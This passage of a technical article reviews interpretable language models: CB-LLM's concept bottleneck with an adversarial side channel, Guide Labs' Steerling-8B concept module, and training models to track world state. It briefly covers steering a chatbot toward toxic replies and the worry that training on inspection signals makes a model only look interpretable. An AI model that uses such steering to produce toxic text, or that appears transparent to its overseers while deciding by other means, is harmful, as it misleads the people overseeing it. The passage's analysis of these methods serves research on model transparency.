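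However, the neurons carry more information than the class alone. Sun and colleagues showed this by deleting individual neurons, which they call concept unlearning. The classifier's linear layer takes only concept scores as input, so deleting a neuron removes its effect on the prediction. When they deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp model, 2,726 of 38,000 test predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews, or 79%, said something was overpriced. Deleting "unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and the language model judged that 313 of those reviews expressed the concept. The correction doesn't change the scores within a class, which is presumably why the "overpriced" neuron can still pick out complaints about prices among the negative reviews.

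This "unlearning" changes what the classifier takes into account but doesn't remove knowledge from the model. RoBERTa still computes the same hidden states, and other concepts may still reflect the price. The model had been about 98% accurate, so most of the changed predictions must now be wrong according to the reviews' star ratings, though a user who considers prices too subjective to count may want that.

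### Why a writing model needs a side channel

A short list of concepts can be enough to classify a review as positive or negative, but not to generate text. Suppose the output layer received only a score for each of AGnews's four topics (world, sport, business and technology). It would have to give the same next-word probabilities after "The striker scored a" and "The match was postponed because of", since both are entirely about sport and would get the same scores. A longer list would help, but it would have to be enormous to cover everything that affects the next word, from grammar to people's names.

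Sun and colleagues therefore put a second layer beside the concept layer. Both read the final hidden state of Llama3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. The concept layer computes the concept values c, and the second layer computes a list of numbers z that have no assigned meaning. The output layer combines them:

token scores = W_c c + W_u z

This is the two-number model from earlier, with c in place of h₁ and z in place of h₂. If z carries the topic along with everything else, the model can predict every word without c.

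To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add an adversary, a linear classifier that tries to predict the concept from z. While the adversary learns to do this, the layer that computes z learns to make it fail. The total loss has five terms:

total loss = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W_c)

- L_c is the error of the concept layer on the text's true concept.
- L_t is the ordinary error on the next token.
- L_d is the adversary's error when it predicts the concept from z. It trains only the adversary.
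- L_e is Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the probability that the adversary gives to concept k. With four topics, it is 0 when the adversary is certain and −ln 4 = −1.39 when it gives each topic 25%. Minimising it removes from z whatever the adversary was using.
- R(W_c) penalises large weights between the concept neurons and the tokens, so that each concept affects only a limited set of words.

The adversary plays no part once training ends, and Sun and colleagues discard it.

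The penalty R applies to W_c but not to W_u, so if c and z both carry the topic, the total loss is slightly lower when the output layer gets the topic from z. Without the adversary, the loss formula therefore slightly favors ignoring the concepts.

### Steering with and without the adversary

The concepts in these experiments were the classes of each dataset. Sun and colleagues measured concept accuracy, which is how often the neuron for a text's correct class had the highest value. To test steering, they set the neuron for one class to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The steerability score is the share of texts that did.

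If the neurons had no effect, the model would write the same mixture of texts whichever class the experimenters chose. With n classes, each chosen equally often, the score would then be 1/n, whatever the mixture. The last row of the table shows this chance level.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy with the adversary | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept accuracy without it | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
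| Steerability with the adversary | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Steerability without it | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Removing the adversary changed concept accuracy by less than half a point but cut steerability by 25 to 55 points. On DBpedia, the model without the adversary classified 99.3% of texts correctly but generated text of the requested class only 21% of the time.

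Chance differs between datasets, so we can compare scores by how far each model gets from chance towards perfect control, (score − chance)/(1 − chance). Without the adversary, this is 0.14 on SST2, 0.38 on Yelp, 0.36 on AGnews and 0.15 on DBpedia. With it, the values are 0.64, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.74. Sun and colleagues describe the model without the adversary as close to random generation. That seems fair for SST2 and DBpedia, but on Yelp and AGnews the neurons kept some influence.

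In the model without the adversary, the concept neurons thus indicate the topic but have little effect on the text, like h₁ in the two-number model. Setting the sport neuron to 100 leaves the original topic in z, and the text mostly follows z. The adversary makes the topic hard to read from z, so the output layer has to rely on c for it. Measuring only concept accuracy would have made the two models look equally good.

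High steerability is a limited kind of control. The concept layer comes after all of Llama's own layers, so setting the sport neuron to 100 adds a bonus to each token's score that is the same at every step and in every sentence. It cannot change the computation behind the current word. Later words change because the model reads the sport words it has already written and continues on that topic. A value of 100 may also be far outside the neuron's normal range. The scores show that the neurons can steer the text, but not how much the model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

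The adversary had little effect on fluency except on SST2. Sun and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, computed with the original Llama3-8B. With the adversary, perplexity rose from 59 to 116 on SST2 and by less than 3 on the other datasets. Compared with an ordinary fine-tuned Llama, CB-LLM's perplexity was about twice as high on Yelp (13.0 against 6.6) and slightly lower on DBpedia. They consider such differences minor because disfluent text can have a perplexity of about 500. They also built CB-LLMs from Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. Steerability was at least 0.86 on every dataset with Llama2-13B, but only 0.62 on AGnews with Mistral-7B.

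### What the adversary leaves behind

Information can remain in a model's representations even when the adversary fails to recover it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used the same technique to remove information about writers' demographics from text classifiers. Their adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier fitted to the finished representations recovered the attributes substantially better than chance. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

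CB-LLM's adversary is linear, so z could also keep the topic in a form that no linear classifier can read. The output layer is linear too and could not easily use such a form, which may be why the method steers well. The steerability score therefore doesn't show whether the side channel still contains a concept. Testing that would require a held-out check, such as fitting a new, more flexible classifier to z after training.

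Even a side channel without any concept information can determine most of the output. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure reliance on the side channel by replacing its value with one that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. In their experiments on images, models trained only for accuracy relied on the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. Penalizing the difference between the predictions before and after the replacement reduced this reliance and made the models respond better to corrected concepts.

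Debot and Marra leave language to future work. A generative CB-LLM would presumably do badly on their measure, since four topic values can't determine the next word. This results from the task, not from a fault in the training, but it means the named concepts explain only a small part of what the model writes.

### The toxicity chatbot

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to safety by fine-tuning Llama3-8B as a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and the other two steer the reply towards harmless or toxic text. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and steering succeeded 91% of the time.

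The detection neurons do not by themselves make the chatbot refuse. A person or another program has to set the reply neurons, and the same control can make the replies toxic. Steering failed in about 9% of cases, which is a lot for a safeguard. The detection result also comes from test data of the same kind as the training data, so it is weak evidence of how well the neurons would detect harmful requests worded to look innocent. In the paper's example, the neuron responds to words such as "kill" and "people". The experiment is better evidence that CB-LLM can separate two labelled kinds of conversation than that it would make a deployed chatbot safe.

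### Later designs with side channels

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey models designed to be interpretable. They count a model as interpretable by design if changing its interpretable parts directly changes its output. In their view, models with side channels, including CB-LLM, still qualify, but their explanations match their computation less closely in exchange for more capability. By this standard, CB-LLM trained without its adversary would barely qualify on SST2 or DBpedia, even though its architecture is identical.

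One alternative is to use the side channel only during training. Moreau and colleagues describe a text classifier called CT-CBM, in which a side channel absorbs what the concepts fail to capture. They remove the channel after training, so the final predictions depend on the concepts alone. This is sensible for classification, where a good set of concepts may be enough, but it is much harder for models that generate text. Steerling-8B is a language model pretrained with a concept layer and a channel for whatever the concepts do not capture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability dropped sharply when its developers tried leaving the channel out, so they kept it.

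## Steerling-8B, a language model pretrained with a concept layer

Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to language models that were already trained, and their text generators had at most 14 concepts. Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, trained an eight-billion-parameter model from scratch with about 33,000 labelled concepts. In its February 2026 release post, *Steerling-8B*, the company calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to training data. It traces tokens to training data with a similarity search, which finds passages that resemble the output but doesn't estimate whether they caused it.

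Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask marker replaces some of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts the originals. To generate text, it starts from a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, in any order. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs also tested it in models that predict the next token.

### Labelling over a trillion tokens

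Pretraining text comes without concept labels, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas to add them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the pipeline in detail. Atlas labels text in chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.

1. A language model with 24 billion parameters, Mistral-Small-3.1, wrote free-form tags for 44 million chunks. A passage about Pokémon got tags such as "video-games" and "shiny-mechanics". This produced about 14 million different tags.
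2. Guide Labs grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and dropped about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent. Mistral named the rest, and Guide Labs merged near-duplicates.
3. Guide Labs trained a much smaller model on 2.3 million labelled chunks and ran it on the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe a passage's topic, roughly 80 describe its tone, and 38 describe the demographic groups it mentions. Only eight cover categories relevant to alignment.

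The labels are fairly noisy. Mistral also rated how well each label fitted its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), with 3 meaning "moderately present". Mistral's own tags averaged 3.62 and the merged concepts 3.50. The small model's labels, the kind Steerling trained on, averaged 2.94. Human raters scored small samples of the tags and concepts somewhat higher than Mistral did.

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also ran a study with people. For each concept c, it listed the words w with the highest lift:

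lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word's score for a concept c measures how much more common the word is in chunks labelled with c than in all chunks. Nine annotators saw only the word lists based on this score, for 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and rated the words as incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

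This is good evidence that Atlas names its clusters about as well as people would. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling, so the study can't show that a concept inside the model means what its name suggests.

### The concept module

Steerling's 32 layers produce a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Steerling splits h into three parts before the output layer, whereas an ordinary model would pass h straight to that layer.

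The first part comes from the known concepts, the 33,732 on the Atlas list. A small network takes h as input and gives each concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, and the known part is the weighted sum k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ.

A second network does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels, and gives the sum û. Whatever remains of the hidden state is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The output layer then receives

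h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The score of a token y, called its logit, is the product of h̄ with the token's stored vector g_y, so it splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k̂ · g_y + û · g_y + ε · g_y

The first term splits into one contribution per known concept, kᵢ(Kᵢ · g_y), and the second splits the same way by discovered concept. The finished model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones, so an explanation has at most 160 concepts plus the residual.

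The discovered concepts serve the same purpose as CB-LLM's side channel, but they are separate pieces that people can inspect and try to name. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, typing errors, and broken Unicode. The concepts got these names after training, so the names are as open to doubt as any other explanation of a finished model.

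### Splitting one logit

Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the model is choosing between "goal" and "court". Let h = (3, 1), with token vectors (2, 1) for "goal" and (0, 2) for "court". There are two known concepts and one discovered concept:

- "Sport" has activation 0.9 and vector (2, 0), so it adds (1.8, 0).
- "Law" has activation 0.1 and vector (0, 2), so it adds (0, 0.2).
- The discovered concept has activation 0.5 and vector (1, 1), so it adds (0.5, 0.5).

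The residual is what is left of h, which is (0.7, 0.3). Multiplying each part with the token vectors gives the contributions.

| Part | "goal" | "court" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Law | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Discovered concept | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Residual | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Logit | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The difference matters most, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If these were the only two tokens, "goal" would have a probability of 99.3%. Setting "sport" to 0 and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the difference to 1.4 and the probability to 80%. We could have calculated this from the table without running the model.

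### What the algebra guarantees

The contributions would add up to the logit with any concepts, because the residual makes up for any error in them. For example, if we replace the vector for "sport" with an arbitrary one, (0, 2), then "sport" adds 1.8 to "goal", and the residual becomes (2.5, −1.5), which adds 3.5. With 0.2 from "law" and 1.5 from the discovered concept, the total is still 7.0.

The reconstructed hidden state h̄ therefore equals the original h exactly. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes removing the concept information from the hidden state to get the residual, then adding it back. So when nobody edits a concept, the finished model would write the same text without the module. The module affects the output only when Guide Labs alters the sum during training or when a user changes one of the sum's parts.

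The guarantee is therefore only that the logits change by the predicted amount when a user edits an activation and keeps the residual fixed. It doesn't establish that a label such as "sport" accurately describes what the activation encodes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* itself gives an example of leakage, in which a "sports" variable also encodes gender. The label would then be incomplete even though the variable's contribution was numerically correct.

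The algebra also doesn't show how the 32 layers compute h. They may work out the next word in an entirely different way, and the module would still split the result into named parts. Guide Labs accepts this limit, describing its property as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and not a claim that people can understand the entire model.

### The training losses

Whether the concepts mean anything depends on training. The total loss has four terms, which Guide Labs weighted equally:

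total loss = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the error on the masked tokens, computed from h̄.

L_concept compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label belongs to a chunk, not to a particular token, so Guide Labs combines the activations k_t at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

Three tokens with activations of 0.5 each give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. One token with an activation near 1 is enough to satisfy the label, so the model can place the concept anywhere in the passage. Atlas records only the concepts it found, but the loss treats all others as absent.

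L_rec trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of h that the known concepts on the chunk's label list leave out. The target for û is h − k̂*, where k̂* is the sum of those known concepts' vectors.

L_indep penalises covariance between k̂ and û, to stop the discovered concepts from duplicating the known ones. It serves a similar purpose to CB-LLM's adversary and has a similar weakness, since it detects only linear relationships. Of the three added losses, only L_concept adjusts the layers below, because L_rec and L_indep adjust only the network for discovered concepts.

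### Feeding in the true labels

Early in training, the concept activations are close to random, and L_LM can cause leakage. Guide Labs therefore sometimes replaces the predicted sum k̂ with the true sum k̂*, a technique called teacher forcing. It does the same for the discovered concepts, replacing û with its target.

At first, both replacements happened at every step. For known concepts, the probability of replacement fell to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining and stayed there. For discovered concepts, it reached 0.5 only at the end of pretraining. During mid-training, a further stage on 150 billion tokens, Guide Labs gradually lowered the probability for known concepts to 0 and kept the probability for discovered concepts at 0 throughout. By the end, the model relied entirely on its own predictions, as it must in use.

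When both replacements happen together, the two parts are k̂* and h − k̂*, which add up to h. The output layer therefore receives the ordinary hidden state at the start of pretraining, and its input depends on the model's own concept predictions only later.

In an experiment on a smaller model, the schedule affected how well each known concept's vector matched its name. Guide Labs measured this by finding the tokens each vector raised most and asking Mistral to rate the match from 1 to 5. The rating rose to about 3.7 when the probability for known concepts stopped at 0.5, but stalled near 2.6 when that probability fell to 0 during pretraining. Performance on ordinary benchmarks was the same either way, so benchmarks would not have revealed the weaker match.

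Guide Labs also applies dropout to the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training. This forces the output layer to work with some of the residual information missing, and is the main part of training that pushes the model to encode information in the concepts.

### What the concept layer costs

Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens in total, using about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The main run took about 21 days on 320 A100 chips. Guide Labs compared the model with older open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The comparison used the average score on seven benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

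| Base model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six models. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, a math benchmark, and its mid-training included a lot of mathematics. On the other six benchmarks, Steerling averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for Llama 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling averages 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five other models.

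These models differ in data, compute and design, so the table doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. To measure that effect, Guide Labs trained series of smaller models on the same data, with and without the layer. In each series, loss falls roughly as C^α, where C is compute. Adding concepts changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. Taken literally, these exponents mean that loss falls faster with added compute in models with concepts.

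Guide Labs doesn't take this literally. The concept list has the same length at every model size, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and 4% of Steerling's. This puts small models with concepts at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer causes "a small, fixed per-backbone offset", not a penalty that grows with model size.

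The results are evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, at least in the range tested. The evidence that the penalty is fixed is weaker. The largest run in the comparison used only about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, although Guide Labs describes the evidence as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much as that largest run, and the comparison has no ordinary model of Steerling's size. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

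### Training without the residual

The concept layer's small effect on performance also depends on the residual, which lets the output layer receive everything in h. In the original plan, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), the module had no residual and passed on only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to go through concepts.

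Guide Labs decided to keep the residual based on a comparison of models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four, levelled off around 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

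Part of the loss may come from how the company stores the discovered concepts. To save memory, it builds all 101,196 vectors from combinations of 256 shared ones. Their sum can therefore span only 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, and the few active known concepts are unlikely to cover the rest. In a separate experiment, storing the vectors in full raised the concepts' share of the output from about 80% to 90%, but it would have made that part of the model about 15 times larger.

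Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" in its software package's documentation. The phrase reasonably describes the residual's size, but not how much its absence matters when a model is trained without it. Deleting the residual from the finished Steerling would be a different and more direct test, because dropout during training has partly prepared the model for its removal.

### How interpretable the finished model is

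Guide Labs tracked four measures. Concept loss and independence loss are L_concept and L_indep measured on new text. Concept share is the fraction of a logit's total size that comes from known and discovered concepts together. Name match is the 1 to 5 rating of concept vectors described above.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
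| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept share | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Name match | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept share is easy to misread because it combines known and discovered concepts. In the worked example, known concepts contribute 3.8 to the logit for "goal", the discovered concept 1.5 and the residual 1.7. The concept share is 5.3/7.0, or 76%, but named concepts contribute only 54%. Guide Labs' figure of about 88% also combines the two kinds, so it doesn't measure how much of Steerling's output goes through the Atlas concepts. A residual of 12% can also determine which of two tokens with similar logits ranks higher.

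Steerling's concept loss, 0.002 after rounding, is almost no evidence that the model detects concepts well. Atlas gave each chunk in its held-out test about eight of the 33,732 possible labels. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002, because it would be almost right about the thousands of absent concepts. Steerling may well detect concepts much better than this predictor, but the rounded loss is too coarse to show the difference.

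In the smaller models, all four measures improved with compute, and Guide Labs concludes that models become easier to understand as they grow. Name match improved mainly with more training text, and independence with more parameters. Steerling did better than the trend predicted on independence and slightly worse on concept share (87.6% against a predicted 91.5%) and name match (3.77 against 3.87). Ismail and colleagues had earlier measured detection by AUC, which a predictor can't inflate by guessing that every concept is absent, and found that it stayed flat as models grew. The evidence that scaling improves independence and name match is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves detection.

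Ismail and colleagues also fitted probes for the same concepts to the concept part and to the residual. The probes on the concept part did better at every size. This useful check shows that the residual carries less of this information, but it may still carry some.

### Steering

Editing an activation in the module only adds a fixed bonus to certain tokens, as in CB-LLM. For finer control, Guide Labs adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers, at the positions that are still masked. The later layers can then respond to it, but its effect can no longer be predicted exactly.

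Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts. Mistral gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained model, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
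| Pretrained model, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt worked better overall than steering. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. The company says this is because pretraining included no such additions.

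Guide Labs therefore trained Steerling to respond to added concept vectors. In four short phases of mid-training, it added a concept's vector at tokens labelled with that concept. One new loss encouraged the module to activate the concept, and another encouraged the model to output words typical of it. In a comparison on the same data, these phases raised the concept score only slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139. Benchmark results changed little. Most of the improvement in the concept score thus came from the rest of mid-training. The final combined score is about the same as the score from prompting the pretrained model.

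Suppressing a concept by subtracting its vector lowers the logits of related words, but it also raises those of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" made the model favour words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs now subtracts only the positive contributions. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes making the model safer by finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them. Its example is a prompt that led the model to write instructions for explosive devices. This could be a convenient way to fix a known failure, but harmful content can also pass through the discovered concepts or the residual.

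### Are the concept labels only decorative?

The main objection comes from a LessWrong post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, whose author suspects that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals used to inspect it.

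In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs argues that the concepts, unlike a probe fitted afterwards, are part of the computation that produces the output. The company recognises that the residual could carry most of the prediction, which would make the split between concepts and residual "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". It relies on the added losses and residual dropout to prevent this, and reports the concepts' share of the prediction as a check.

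This answers the strongest version of the objection. Changing a concept does change the output, and the name ratings and steering scores suggest that the change usually fits the label. But being part of the computation means little when the residual restores h regardless of the concepts. The objection also concerns the model's decisions, which earlier layers may have determined before the module receives h. The concepts that never responded to steering after pretraining are some evidence of a gap between the module and those layers, because the vector that the output layer uses for each of them was not one that earlier layers used to represent the concept.

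Guide Labs ran all of these evaluations itself. The weights are public, and a developer at Classmethod ran the model on a local machine (*Can You See What's Inside?*), so outsiders could delete the residual from the finished model and measure what it can still do. A stronger test would train a second model on shuffled concept labels, as Park's experiment did with image models. If the second model's concept share were just as high, the share would not show whether the labels matter. This test requires retraining, and Guide Labs' package does not include the training code.

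## Teaching a model to represent the state of the world it reads about

Steerling's labels mostly describe a passage's topic, which usually stays the same throughout, but the facts in a story change from sentence to sentence. A language model that loses track of them contradicts itself. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. Its answers were "lower" to 60 and 41, then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies.

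### A story in which an object moves twice

The world state of a short story is a list of facts that each sentence can change:

| Sentence | Where the key is | Where the box is |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the kitchen drawer, and a box stands in the hall. | kitchen drawer | hall |
| Tom puts the key in the box. | in the box, in the hall | hall |
| Mia carries the box to the attic. | in the box, in the attic | attic |

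The third sentence moves the key without mentioning it. "Tom took the key from the drawer" would contradict the story, although "key" and "drawer" appeared together earlier. A model can rule out that continuation from the second sentence alone. To write that Tom went to the attic for the key, it has to combine the second and third sentences.

### Predicting the situation as well as the next sentence

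Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, trained models to predict such states. Their method, SituationSupervision, uses BART, a language model with two halves. An encoder turns the text so far, T, into hidden states, and a decoder writes the next text, T′, from them. Li and colleagues add a second decoder, which reads the same hidden states and has to write a description of the current state, S, in sentences such as "the key is in the box". Training maximises

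Σ log p(T′ | T) + Σ log p(S | T)

The first sum covers all training examples. The second sum is an auxiliary loss with λ = 1 and covers only the examples with a state description. The finished model can write text without the second decoder.

State descriptions are expensive, so the method can also infer missing ones. Li and colleagues train another model to predict the next text from a state description. For each unlabelled example, they sample several descriptions and keep the one with the highest p(S | T) × p(T′ | S), where T is the text so far, S is the description and T′ is the next text. Suppose the story continues "Tom climbs to the attic to get the key". The description "the key is in the drawer" might have a probability of 0.5 given the story so far, but give this continuation a probability of only 0.01, for a score of 0.005. "The key is in the attic" might have a probability of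 only 0.3 but give the continuation a probability of 0.2, for a score of 0.06, so it becomes the training target. Training can use the next sentence because it is already in the data.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In TextWorld, a text adventure, the model writes the player's next action in a house full of locked doors and containers, and a simulator checks whether the action is possible. In TRIP, the model judges whether each sentence of a five-sentence story is physically plausible, and its answer for a story counts as correct only if every judgement is right.

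| Training data | TextWorld: possible actions | TRIP: stories correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 texts | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 texts, 500 with states | 80.5% | 43.6% |
| The same, with missing states inferred | 83.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,000 texts, all with states | 81.5% | 43.0% |
| 10,000 texts, no states | 83.6% | not given |

With 500 state descriptions and inferred states, the model did about as well on TextWorld as a model trained on 9,000 more texts. The second decoder alone added only 1.1 points there, less than the standard error of either score, so most of the gain came from the inferred states. On TRIP, the second decoder produced the whole 7-point gain.

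State labels look very efficient compared with extra text, but ordinary text usually costs much less than text with state labels. The result therefore matters most for specialised tasks with few examples, or where a program can produce the labels.

Supervision made the model more reliable, and anyone who keeps the second decoder can read the model's estimate of the state. The scores don't show whether that estimate affects the next sentence.

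### Which facts to supply

TextWorld's simulator records the full state of the house, including rooms the player hasn't entered. When Li and colleagues used this full state as the target, 78.0% of actions were possible, slightly fewer than with no state labels. The 81.5% in the table came from using only facts that were known from the text so far and causally relevant, meaning that changing them would change which actions could plausibly come next.

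Supervising the full state probably did worse because it requires the encoder to represent facts that the text doesn't contain. Even a known fact may be useless for predicting what comes next. *Supervise What Decides Success* found something similar in its planning system, where supervising quantities outside the success criterion did not change the success rate.

In a second version of the method, GPT-3 receives examples with state descriptions in its prompt and writes out the state before it judges a TRIP story. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 62.8% with the dataset's original state labels, and to 68.1% with labels that Li and colleagues designed to be known and relevant. They ran each prompting experiment only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

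### Putting true state into the training text

A simpler way to supply the state is to write it into the training text. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) does this for a model that reads chess games as lists of moves. The move "g1 f3" gives the starting and ending squares but doesn't name the piece. During training, some moves, chosen at random, begin with the piece's letter, as in "N g1 f3" for a knight. The model has to predict these tokens too, and after an "N" it can only predict the starting square well if it tracks where the knights are. The training target is still the model's output, so this method supervises the hidden states only indirectly.

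*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) reports how much the letters helped. For each of 1,000 positions, the model received the game so far, without any letters, and the starting square of the next move, and had to name an ending square. Perplexity (lower is better) was measured on a separate set of games.

| Training games | Legal moves without letters | Legal moves with letters | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
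|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% | 23.6 | 15.9 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 7.7 | 7.4 |

The benefit almost vanished once the model had enough games to learn from. With 15,000 games, the letters reduced the number of moves that the piece could never make, such as a bishop moving like a knight, from 168 to 20, but moves through another piece rose from 48 to 58. The letters identify the moving piece but give no direct information about which pieces block its path.

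*Baked-in State Probing* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) moved from chess to Alchemy, a dataset of instructions such as "throw out the orange beaker". BART reads the initial contents of a row of beakers and the instructions so far, then predicts the next instruction. Two state-trained models also learn to write out the current contents, one as a separate task and the other by sometimes writing them just before the next instruction.

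| Model | Single beakers correct | All beakers correct | Next instruction possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state in training | 75.0% (probe) | 7.6% (probe) | 48% |
| State as a separate task | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| State before the instruction | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

For the last column, each model chose among 100 candidate instructions, and random choice would have scored about 46%. A linear probe could read the contents of most beakers from the ordinary model, yet that model chose possible instructions no more often than chance. The model seems to represent the state without using it, though the probe may have succeeded because many beakers kept the contents listed in the input. Training on the state improved both the probe's accuracy and the model's choice of instructions. The test had only 100 cases, so the difference between 70% and 74% means little.

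These experiments used perfect labels from a game or a simulated world, which Toshniwal and colleagues acknowledge most real settings don't offer. Toshniwal's thesis also tests imperfect labels. A separate program identified words in a collection of novels that referred to the same person or thing, and inserted reminders in brackets after some of them. GPT-2 trained on this text correctly predicted the last word of new passages 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.1% for GPT-2 trained on the plain novels. The gain was clearest for nouns and names. The reminders also caused some errors, such as ending a passage about horses with the name "jenny". TRIP offers similar evidence, since Li and colleagues wrote state descriptions for only 16 stories and had GPT-3 produce the rest. Imperfect labels can help, but neither experiment measured how much better perfect ones would have been.

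In more recent work, too, improvements depend on what the added targets cover. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) trains models to predict the situation before or after an action, which improved their predictions of verbs more than of nouns. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) adds two tasks to chess training, predicting legal moves and predicting the next board position. Each task made a 14-billion-parameter model modestly better at choosing the best move.

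### What models learn without state labels

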